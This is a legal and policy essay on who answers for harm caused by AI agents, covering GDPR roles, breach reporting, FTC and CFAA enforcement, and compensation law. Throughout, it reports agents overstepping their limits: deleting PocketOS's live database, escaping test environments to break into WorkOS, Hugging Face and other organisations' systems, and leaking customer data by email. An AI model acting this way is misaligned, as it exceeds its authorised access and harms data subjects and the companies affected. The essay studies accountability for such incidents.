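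Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. Few people would have predicted the exact chain of events at PocketOS, but many would have predicted that an agent able to run commands might damage something within its reach. Requiring people to have foreseen the exact events would excuse almost everyone, while a description as broad as "something may go wrong" would make everyone responsible for everything.

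A sensible middle course is to hold deployers responsible for harm an agent does with the records and keys available to it. A deployer may not know what an agent will do next, but it can find out what the agent can access. By this test, surprise at what the agent did does not excuse PocketOS. Its founder complained that the company did not know what the key permitted, and if that was hard to discover, some of the responsibility shifts to Railway.

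The agent that got into WorkOS had escaped the environment that was supposed to limit its reach. Even so, the researcher was testing its skill at breaking into systems, so this type of harm was foreseeable even if the victim was not. By contrast, if an agent that books restaurant tables broke into a hospital's records, there might well be nobody who deserved blame the first time it happened.

Once an incident has been published, it would be harder to claim that a similar one was a surprise, because people ought to know about the first. This is another reason to regret how little the public has learned about the Indian cases. A company's promise to answer for whatever its agents do would cover even the first incident, because it does not depend on foresight, but few companies are likely to make that promise without limits.

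Perhaps society can live with the gaps that remain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view from Simpson and Müller, who observe that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. People accept this, and Simpson and Müller would accept it for AI too if failures are as rare as is technically feasible and the risk to each person is as small as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this invites engineers to set the standard by which others judge them. They note that courts have been moving away from relying only on professional opinion in medical negligence cases, partly because it can reflect the profession's interests. The objection is good, especially when the risk falls on data subjects who never agreed to it.

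### Blaming the nearest person

People may blame whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents and their press coverage, and introduced the term for cases in which responsibility wrongly falls on a person who had limited control over an automated system. Elish explains, in a passage quoted in the Observer column *Moral crumple zones*, that while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. The column mentions the safety driver in the Uber case, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France plane.

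The replies to Matthias can create the same injustice if they are applied carelessly. The handbook chapter calls the user "the most obvious culprit" because the commander or car owner in its examples knew the risks and chose to use the machine. An employee whose company installed the agent did not make that choice. Taking responsibility in advance can also go wrong if a manager assigns the agent to a junior colleague who cannot change its permissions. A colleague who accepts under orders hardly meets Kiener's requirement of a volunteer in a suitable position.

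Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's "tracing" condition helps to tell a responsible person from a scapegoat. It requires that, for each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in the system's design, development or use understands what it can and cannot do, is aware of their role in answering for it, and is able to fulfil that role. An employee with a few seconds to approve each of an agent's emails would probably fail this test, but the manager who decided that a few seconds were enough might well pass it.

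### Making the agent a legal person

Some scholars would give agents a legal status of their own. The law already treats companies as persons, so a machine's lack of feeling does not rule this out. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart and reassemble. An agent could, for example, be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote. Leibo and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI agents.

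Their best argument concerns an agent with no owner. They imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. Courts faced a similar problem with ships whose owners were abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and maritime law allowed them to seize the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. A court could likewise seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software.

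The main objection to giving agents legal personhood is that it would shield companies. A company could give a risky agent very little money and tell anyone it harmed to claim against the agent. Courts seize ships to get past owners who hide behind shell companies, and a seized ship usually sells for something at auction. A copy of an agent may be worth almost nothing, and an agent with legal personhood and an empty account could serve as one more shell.

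Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise a related worry about "electronic personhood", which a European Parliament resolution put forward in 2017. They fear that this status, even if it helped victims get compensation, would draw attention away from the people at fault and from those who could prevent the next accident. Lawmakers could keep the owner liable alongside the agent, but the agent's legal status would then add little whenever the owner was known.

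The agents that PocketOS and WorkOS dealt with both had owners, although WorkOS did not know whose agent it was dealing with until the researcher came forward. Leibo and colleagues also want agents to have a stable "address", such as an entry with a registration authority, that others can use to identify them. Such a register could list each agent's human owner without making the agent a person.

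## Which organisation regulators and prosecutors hold to account

A regulator can make a company explain what its agent did without first deciding whether anyone deserves blame. European data protection law helps by assigning each company a role based on what it decides about the data. American regulators rely on broader consumer protection rules, while American prosecutors have to prove what a person intended when an agent breaks into a computer. The same company may therefore be answerable under one law but not another.

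### Controllers and processors

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, and the UK has a similar version. The GDPR covers information about identifiable people, so a leaked trade secret or server password may fall outside it. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the party that decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data for the controller and may do so only on the controller's documented instructions.

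A regulator identifies the controller separately for each use of the data. It establishes who decided the purpose of that use and who made the main choices about how to carry it out, such as whose data to use, how long to keep it and who would receive it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national regulators issue common guidance, calls these main choices the "essential means". A processor can choose practical details, such as which software to use, without becoming a controller. The regulator gives more weight to what each company does than to the label in its contract.

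In the email case, the company wanted to write to a customer and connected the agent to its records to do so. The agent chose which records to query and in what order, but the company is still the controller. The Spanish regulator, AEPD, confirms in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that a controller keeps that role whatever means it uses, including agents. To work out the roles of other companies, AEPD suggests starting with the role each would have if the deployer did the same work without an agent. The deployer then has to account for any extra data use the agent introduces.

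| Party in the email case | Usual role | What could make it a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Controller | Already one, because the task and the records are its own |
| Employee who gives the task | Neither, because the employee acts as part of the company | Using the records for private ends |
| Agent builder | Processor if it hosts the agent; neither if it only sells software that runs on the deployer's machines | Using the records for its own purposes |
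| Model developer | Processor if it receives the records in the text sent to its model; neither if the model runs on the deployer's machines | Keeping the records to train its own models |
| Host of the database or mail server | Processor | Using the records for its own purposes |

The legal role of an outside service that the agent queries depends on what data they exchange. In the AEPD's analysis, a service that only supplies opening hours or share prices, and cannot link the request to a person, has no role under data protection law. A service that receives customers' details to translate them for the deployer is a processor. A service that supplies personal data from its own records is usually a controller itself.

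Processors can also hire other processors. An agent builder that passes customer records to the model developer needs the deployer's authorisation and remains liable to the deployer for the developer's work. AEPD expects the deployer to document these data flows and identify every company involved. This could be difficult if the agent finds new services while it works, which is a good reason to restrict the services it can use.

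### When a processor exceeds its instructions

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the rules by deciding for itself why and how to use data counts as a controller for that use. If the agent builder keeps the deployer's customer records and uses them to improve its product without permission, the builder must answer for that use as a controller, while the deployer remains the controller of the original email.

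Responsibility is harder to assign when a hosted agent exceeds its instructions without anyone at the builder deciding that it should. *Engineering GDPR compliance in the age of agentic AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes an agent that disclosed data to unvetted summarisation and translation services. *Rise of the Helpful Machines*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, says that an agent making the decision itself raises a novel question about who is the controller or processor.

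The wording of Article 28(10) suggests that a malfunction alone does not make the builder a controller, because the builder becomes one only if it determined a purpose. The deployer would remain the controller, though the builder may still have failed in its duties as a processor. The case for treating the builder as a controller is stronger if it designed the agent to choose freely which companies receive customers' data, since that is one of the essential choices about the processing.

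In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that regulators can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf. The case concerned a COVID-19 app that a company had developed for Lithuania's public health centre. The court made exceptions for a processor that acts for its own purposes, departs from the controller's arrangements, or acts in a way to which the controller cannot reasonably have consented. If a hosted agent ignored a deployer's narrow written instructions, the deployer could use these exceptions. A deployer that wrote only "deal with this customer" would have a much weaker defence, because almost anything the agent did would fit that instruction.

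The roles are also uncertain when an agent belongs to an outsider. The researcher whose agent copied WorkOS's records had not decided to collect them. But storing personal data counts as using it under the GDPR, so if that law applied, the researcher would probably have become a controller after finding the records and deciding what to do with them. WorkOS would have remained the controller of its sales records and responsible for protecting them.

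### Duties that apply whatever the agent decided

A controller must follow the GDPR's principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. A regulator investigating the email can ask why the agent had access to the full customer table, who assessed the risk, and what checks applied to outgoing mail. It does not need to know why the agent included those details, because a company that cannot answer these questions will struggle to show that it complied.

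In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) anticipates that organisations may try to blame agents for errors. It rejects this excuse because agents are not legal entities and organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information. The ICO accepts that developers and deployers lack full control over an agent's behaviour, but points out that they decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. Philosophers give much the same reply to Matthias. The report is early thinking rather than formal guidance (Inside Global Tech, *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, 2026).

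#### Limiting and securing the data

A company may use only the personal data that its purpose requires. The AEPD gives the example of a company that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. The ICO likewise tells organisations not to give agents access to information just because it might be useful later. An agent writing to one customer rarely needs the full customer table, so the company in the email case may have broken the law before the agent sent anything.

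Controllers and processors must both secure the data with measures that suit the risk. In December 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU Court of Justice held that a leak does not by itself prove the measures were inadequate, but that the controller has to prove they were adequate. A company that gave an agent broad access and never tested it would find this hard to prove.

AEPD offers a minimum standard, the "Rule of 2", adapted from browser security. Without human supervision, an agent should never be able to process information from sources the company does not control, access sensitive information and act automatically all at once. AEPD's example of a forbidden agent is one that reads any incoming email, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and sends replies by itself. The agent in the email case comes close to this example, since it queried an outside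 service, read customer records and sent a message. AEPD treats the rule only as a starting point, because an agent that passes it may still use more personal data than it needs.

#### Assessing the risk beforehand

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. If the assessment finds a high risk that the controller cannot reduce, the controller must consult the regulator before going ahead. AEPD expects a controller that adds an agent to repeat its risk analysis and review any impact assessment it already has. It does not think every agent needs an impact assessment, because the risk depends on the agent and its work.

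*Spotlight on agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, notes that the GDPR requires companies to settle many questions in advance, which is difficult when the agent decides the details later. Bristows suggests that companies may have to limit what the agent can do. This makes the agent less flexible, but the alternative is to expose customers to risks that the company has not considered.

#### Reporting a breach

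A personal data breach is a failure of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. A breach can be accidental, so the email would count. The deletion at PocketOS would also count if the GDPR applied and the database contained renters' details. Article 33 sets the deadlines for telling the controller and the regulator, and Article 34 covers telling the people affected.

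| Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Which breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Controller | Without undue delay after becoming aware | All |
| Controller | Regulator | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware | All except those unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk |
| Controller | Data subjects | Without undue delay | Those likely to create a high risk for them, with some exceptions |

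A controller can send details of a breach in stages as it learns more, but it must give reasons if it misses the 72-hour deadline. It must also keep a record of every breach, even those it does not have to report. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches.

According to EDPB guidance, a controller becomes aware when it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data. The 72-hour reporting deadline runs from then, not from when an agent sends an email. Under the GDPR, the five days WorkOS took to notice the outsider's agent would not have counted towards the deadline, but a regulator could have asked why the company's monitoring missed the activity. Without such scrutiny, a company could avoid reporting breaches by not watching its agents.

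### When a fine requires fault

Regulators can order a company to change or stop its use of an agent without proving that anyone was at fault, but they need to show fault to impose a fine. The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, that a regulator may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. Negligence can include cases where the company did not realise it was breaking the law but should have.

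The regulator does not have to identify a guilty employee or show that managers knew about the infringement. So the company in the email case gains nothing by showing that no employee chose to disclose the details. The outcome depends on whether the company was careless in giving the agent its access, setting its limits or supervising it.

The maximum fine for failures in security, impact assessment or breach reporting is €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both figures double for breaches of the basic principles, which include keeping data confidential and using no more of it than necessary.

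Under the GDPR, a company that took every reasonable precaution should not be fined if its agent leaked data anyway. It would still have to explain its precautions and, unless the risk was negligible, report the breach. The duty to answer is thus separate from fault, much as it is for Kiener. People harmed by the leak may also have a claim for compensation.

### Whether data protection law still fits

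Ana Beduschi, a law professor at the University of Exeter, argued in a 2026 study that the GDPR remains a suitable baseline for agents but is not enough on its own. In the university's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, she describes agents as sophisticated tools that people and organisations deploy. She therefore rejects treating agents as controllers.

Beduschi writes that AI agents can choose methods and the order of tasks, so they shape how a company uses data even though the company remains the controller. Their autonomy can also complicate the chain of accountability, which makes it harder for people to obtain, transfer or erase their data. Erasure is especially difficult when someone's data has already influenced an agent's evolving decisions. A company could delete a customer's record and still be unable to tell whether the data affects what the agent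 does.

Her remedy is for developers to build in measures that protect data and make oversight possible, and for deployers to check that those measures are switched on, audit the agent's outputs and report incidents. She also wants more continuous oversight of the whole system as agents become more autonomous.

National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026) takes the opposing view, that agents undermine the basic assumptions of privacy law. It argues that the law depends on consent, on limiting data use to stated purposes, and on distinguishing personal data from other data. Because an agent that pursues open-ended goals and works out its own methods challenges all three, the article calls for rethinking privacy law.

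The objection is strongest on purposes, because a company cannot easily tell customers what it will do with their data if its agent will work that out later. The ICO warns that companies may respond by describing their purposes too broadly. But this does not make it much harder to decide who should answer. If an agent uses records for a purpose nobody specified, the company that gave it the records is still the obvious one to question, and its failure to set a clear purpose counts against it.

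European regulators have so far taken this view. In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned that organisations deploying highly autonomous agents remain fully accountable for reducing the risks, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU authority for a number of global technology companies, said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) that it had been engaging with several of them in recent weeks about agents and related model training. Such guidance does not bind the courts, which may still divide responsibility between deployers and builders differently.

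### The US Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, although many states have privacy laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended harm.

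Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that he wanted to apply existing consumer protection and product liability law to agents before considering new powers, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*. Ferguson also objected to describing agents as if they were people, because companies could use such language to avoid liability for outcomes they had caused. He argued that nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" when a tool does what someone told it to do.

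The comparison suits a company whose agent harms customers while following instructions. It fits less well when an agent breaks into another company's systems without being told to. The FTC would then have a better argument that the company running the agent used a dangerous tool without containing it properly, which would require evidence about that company's precautions.

#### Ferguson's earlier restraint

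Two years earlier, as a commissioner, Ferguson had opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that the FTC needed proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. He also thought the FTC exceeded its authority by penalising a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. With Ferguson as chairman, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order at the end of 2025.

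Zweifel-Keegan treats the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, another AI company, as the turning point in Washington's thinking. But Ferguson's two positions are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the Rytr case concerned what customers might do with a tool, whereas OpenAI was running the agents itself and they had already broken into Hugging Face's systems.

His reasoning in the Rytr case could still protect a model developer in the email case. The developer could say that it supplied a general-purpose model and that the deployer chose to connect it to customer records. The deployer would have a weaker defence, especially if it had promised to keep customers' details confidential. An agent builder could also face action if it had exaggerated its product's safeguards.

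#### The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR

The FTC has been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported at the end of September 2026 that the agency had opened the inquiry earlier that year and would soon demand information. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the inquiry reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents left their test environments.

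By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Reports up to early December described demands for evidence, not findings that a company had broken the law.

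Even a finding against a company might have limited immediate consequences, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. More often it obtains an order requiring the company to change its practices, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. The order could still matter a great deal to a developer if it restricted how the developer tests or releases agents.

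### Why hacking law fits badly

The Hugging Face case also raised the possibility of criminal charges. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report that OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's live systems without direct human instruction. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The lawyers consider whether such incidents could make a company liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law.

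At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident. The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment" (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). American courts can hold a company criminally liable for what an employee does at work, because they can attribute the employee's intentions to the company. The law doesn't recognise any intentions in an AI agent, so prosecutors have to find intent in a person.

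The CFAA's main offences require a person to intentionally access a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. Even its provision on recklessly caused damage requires intentional access. Johnson reports that, under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had directed the agents to break into anything. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not pursue a CFAA charge under the present law.

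The problem of intent does not arise when a criminal sends an agent to break into a system, because the criminal intends the intrusion. Alston & Bird (2026) point out that in an accidental intrusion, the agent may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods outside its authorised scope. That seems to describe the WorkOS incident, where the researcher apparently intended only a test.

Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, disagrees that developers lack the necessary knowledge. He told Johnson that only the first company to experience such an incident could say it did not know its agents might do this. In his view, after several incidents, another would be at least "knowing".

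The CFAA requires intentional access. Knowing that an agent might escape is different from intending it to enter someone else's computer, just as a driver who knows that speeding is dangerous does not intend to crash. Kajunju is right that a developer can no longer claim surprise, but his argument would fit better under a law that punished recklessness or negligence in running agents.

The law fits the email case even less well. The employee and the agent both had permission to use the customer database and the mail server. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed authorised access merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. Sending that information to the wrong person is not hacking, though it may break privacy law or a contract.

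### A bill on agents that hack

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to make agents' operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, sets out its main terms:

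- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against operators and developers.

The rule for developers would largely remove the problem of proving intent. After the incidents of 2026, the developer of a leading model could hardly deny knowing that it might be able to hack. The dispute would instead be about whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable, which a court can judge from the test environment, network restrictions and monitoring. Murphy has said that executives could face prison if their products cause damage. Prison is a severe penalty for failing to notice a risk they should have known about, so a clear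 definition of reasonable safeguards becomes more important.

The rule for operators is harder to apply. As reported, it depends on what the operator knew its agent would do, so a researcher who believed a test environment was secure might escape liability. Describing an agent as reckless is also odd, since recklessness normally means that a person knew of a risk and took it anyway. The bill would be clearer if it applied that standard to the operator.

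Bailey doubts that changing the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. A rule for agents alone could treat a company whose agent caused an intrusion differently from one whose ordinary software caused the same intrusion. Hawley's call for new AI regulation also put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

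The reported terms would not help the customer whose details were in the email, because the agent did not hack anything. If the customer lived in the EU, the company would probably have to answer to a data protection regulator. An American customer would have to rely on the FTC, a state privacy law or a lawsuit.

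## Who pays for the harm

A regulator's fine goes to the state, so the customer whose details were in the email gets none of it. She has to claim compensation herself, and her chances of getting it depend on where she lives and what happened to her data. Whoever pays her can then try to recover some of the money from the other companies behind the agent, though the contracts between them may leave little to recover.

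### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles anyone who suffers damage because of an infringement to compensation. The damage can be material, such as money lost to a fraudster, or non-material, such as distress. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, publishes the full text in *CHAPTER VIII*. The customer can sue where the company has an establishment or where she lives, and national law may let a non-profit organisation claim for her.

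The deployer is the obvious company to sue because, as the controller, it is liable under Article 82 of the GDPR for damage from any unlawful use of data in which it is involved. A processor, such as a builder that hosts the agent, is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. People who are harmed usually cannot use Article 82 to claim against a builder that only sold the software and never handled the records.

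#### What the customer must prove

The EU Court of Justice set out the conditions in *juris* (C-741/21), decided in April 2024. *Art 82 (1) GDPR* (Lambert, 2026), a barrister's account of the case, describes how a German lawyer kept receiving marketing from juris, a legal publisher, after withdrawing his consent. He claimed the cost of a bailiff and a notary, and compensation for losing control of his data.

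The court held that a claimant must show an infringement, damage, and a causal link between them. An infringement alone does not count as damage, but there is no minimum level of seriousness that the damage must reach. In a 2025 case about a bank that sent a message meant for a job applicant to somebody else, the court accepted that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves that the disclosure caused it.

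The customer in the email case could therefore have a claim even if she lost no money. She would still need an infringement, such as the agent having been given more records than it needed, because a leak alone does not prove one.

#### The narrow exemption

A company escapes liability if it proves it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The publisher in *juris* blamed isolated slips by its employees and argued that preventing every one would be prohibitively expensive. The court ruled that a company cannot escape liability just by blaming a person acting under its authority, because a controller must make sure its employees apply its instructions correctly.

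Companies that run agents are likely to make the same argument about cost, since nobody can reduce an agent's errors to zero. That argument should fail for the same reason. Nearly every infringement involves somebody's mistake, so companies would rarely have to pay if they could avoid liability by blaming one.

A deployer might instead blame the company that hosts its agent. In the Lithuanian app case, the court accepted that a controller may avoid a fine if its processor departed from the agreed arrangements. IAPP's *The CJEU rules on the liability of controllers* warns that a controller may struggle to prove such a departure if the arrangements were unclear or undocumented. A deployer would presumably need at least as much evidence to avoid paying compensation, because it must prove that it was not responsible in any way.

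#### Paying first and dividing the bill later

If the deployer and the hosting builder are both responsible, each is liable to the customer for the entire damage. She can collect the full amount from whichever is easier to sue or more likely to have the money. The company that pays her can then claim back the other's share, a right known as recourse. She doesn't have to work out how much of the harm each company caused. The companies do that between themselves, since they hold the logs and contracts needed to divide responsibility.

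Compensation is often modest. Lambert explains that Article 82 is meant to compensate people, not to punish companies, so an award cannot exceed the damage and does not increase because several infringements affected the same person. National courts set the amounts. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for losing control of data scraped from Facebook. Few people would sue for that, but a leak affecting thousands could still be expensive.

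### How far an agent resembles an employee

Unlike the careless employees in *juris*, the employee in *Morrisons*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2020, was malicious. According to UKSC Blog's *New judgment*, Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain, bore a grudge over a verbal warning. His job included sending the whole workforce's payroll data to the company's external auditors. He sent it, but kept a copy and later posted it on a public website.

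Skelton received an eight-year prison sentence, and more than 5,500 of his colleagues sued Morrisons, according to the UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondent)*. The trial judge found that the company bore no primary responsibility for the leak, so the claim depended on whether it was vicariously liable for what Skelton had done.

The Supreme Court unanimously found for Morrisons. An employer is liable only for wrongs closely connected with the work it authorised, and Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta when he published the data. The court added that vicarious liability can apply to data protection breaches, as Employment Cases Update's *Wm Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants [2020] UKSC 12* notes. An employer could therefore still have to pay if an employee leaks data while doing the job badly.

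A company whose agent strays far from its task can't use the limits on vicarious liability in *Morrisons* as a defence. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by somebody else, such as Skelton's breach of his legal duties, and an AI agent has no legal duties to break. For the same reason, the customer can't use vicarious liability against the company, so a court would have to look at what the company itself did.

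Motive is another difference. Skelton leaked the data for his own reasons, but an agent that exceeds its authority is often still pursuing the task it was given. The agent at PocketOS, for example, deleted the live database during a routine job. The closest parallel to Skelton is probably an outsider who takes over an agent and uses its access, which raises the question of how well the company had secured the agent.

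Employers also rely on the threat of dismissal or prison to discourage people like Skelton. These threats don't work on an agent, so a company has to rely on permissions and checks, and a court could reasonably expect more of both. An employer generally directs its own staff, while a deployer's agent behaves partly as its builder and model developer designed it to. Neither judgment helps decide how much each of those companies should pay.

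The reasoning in *juris* applies better to AI agents because it concerns the controller's own liability. It strictly covers only people acting under a company's authority, but it would be odd if a company could avoid liability by blaming software when it cannot do so by blaming its staff.

### When the agent is a defective product

Product liability law lets injured people claim against manufacturers, including those that never handled their data. The EU's revised rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), cover products that companies first supply or use in the EU after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

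A company that develops an agent or sells somebody else's under its own brand is a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. The model developer may also be liable if its model was a defective component. An injured person can claim the full amount from any liable company, as under Article 82.

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her damage, but she does not have to show that anyone was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

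The directive's introduction also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker of Matthias's lift could no longer excuse itself by saying that the lift had changed its own settings. It might still have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove that defence for some products.

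#### Whether a leak counts as damage

The directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If a defective agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person could claim the cost of recovering them. If a free backup existed, there might be no material loss to claim.

The list does not include data leaks. The introduction distinguishes leaked data from destroyed or corrupted data, and adds that privacy infringements should not "by themselves" trigger liability. The customer in the email case could perhaps claim if the disclosure caused a medically recognised psychological illness, because that counts as personal injury, but few leaks would cause one.

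| What the agent did | Claim under Article 82 of the GDPR | Claim under the product directive |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a customer's details to the wrong person | Yes, if an infringement caused her damage | Not for the leak alone |
| Deleted a person's private photographs | Yes, if an infringement caused the loss | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| Deleted a company's business records | Not for the company; possibly for people in the records | No |
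| Lost a person's money in a mistaken payment | Only if a GDPR infringement caused the loss | No |

ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their bank login details would bear any losses themselves.

The directive may also not cover harm that agents cause during testing, since a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. Jahangir (2026) observes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible when AI systems cause harm before commercial deployment.

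#### The liability law that Europe dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the rules to cover testing and development.

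Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Act regulates how companies build and use AI, which might prevent future leaks, but it gives injured people, such as the customer in this case, no right to compensation.

### Negligence in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 82, so an American customer might sue the company for negligence. A California Legislature analysis restates the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The customer could argue that the company was careless to connect an agent to the full customer table and leave its outgoing mail unchecked.

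In TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, Anna Collard argues that excessive privileges and weak boundaries could be evidence of a breach of duty. Companies often call such errors "misconfiguration", which makes them sound like bad luck. Collard works for a security company, which benefits if businesses worry about this, but her argument is sound because an agent's permissions are among the few things about it that a company can check in advance.

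Harm can be harder to prove than carelessness. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people whose misleading credit files had never left the company could not claim damages in federal court. The customer in the email case has a stronger claim because her details reached an outsider, but she would still have to show how that harmed her.

#### California's ban on blaming the AI

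The California law AB 316 came into force in January 2026. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves, but the law's wording also covers other harms.

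The law creates no new right to compensation, so a claimant must still prove negligence or another ground for liability. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much of the fault is someone else's.

A company that can't argue "the agent decided to send it" could make a similar argument about foreseeability, claiming that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to send such an email. Courts will have to distinguish between the two arguments. The sensible approach is to require the company to support its claim with something it knew or tested, so that the agent's autonomy alone is not enough to show that the harm was unforeseeable.

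### Who the legal agent is

In American law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal is generally liable for what the agent does with the principal's authority. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense because it is not a legal person, but a company that supplies AI can be an agent, as *Mobley v. Workday* shows.

Workday sells HR software, including AI tools that score and rank job applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening features and that every company turned him down. He and other applicants allege that the tools discriminate by age, race, sex or disability. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported in June that a judge had refused to dismiss the claims, but the court has not decided whether they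 are true.

*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) says that Workday argued it was only a software provider, while the employers assumed it was handling compliance. The applicants sued Workday and not the employers, so the case has not tested what the employers assumed. Both beliefs could persist because the vendor thinks its customers make the decisions, while the customers think they have bought a product that already complies with the law.

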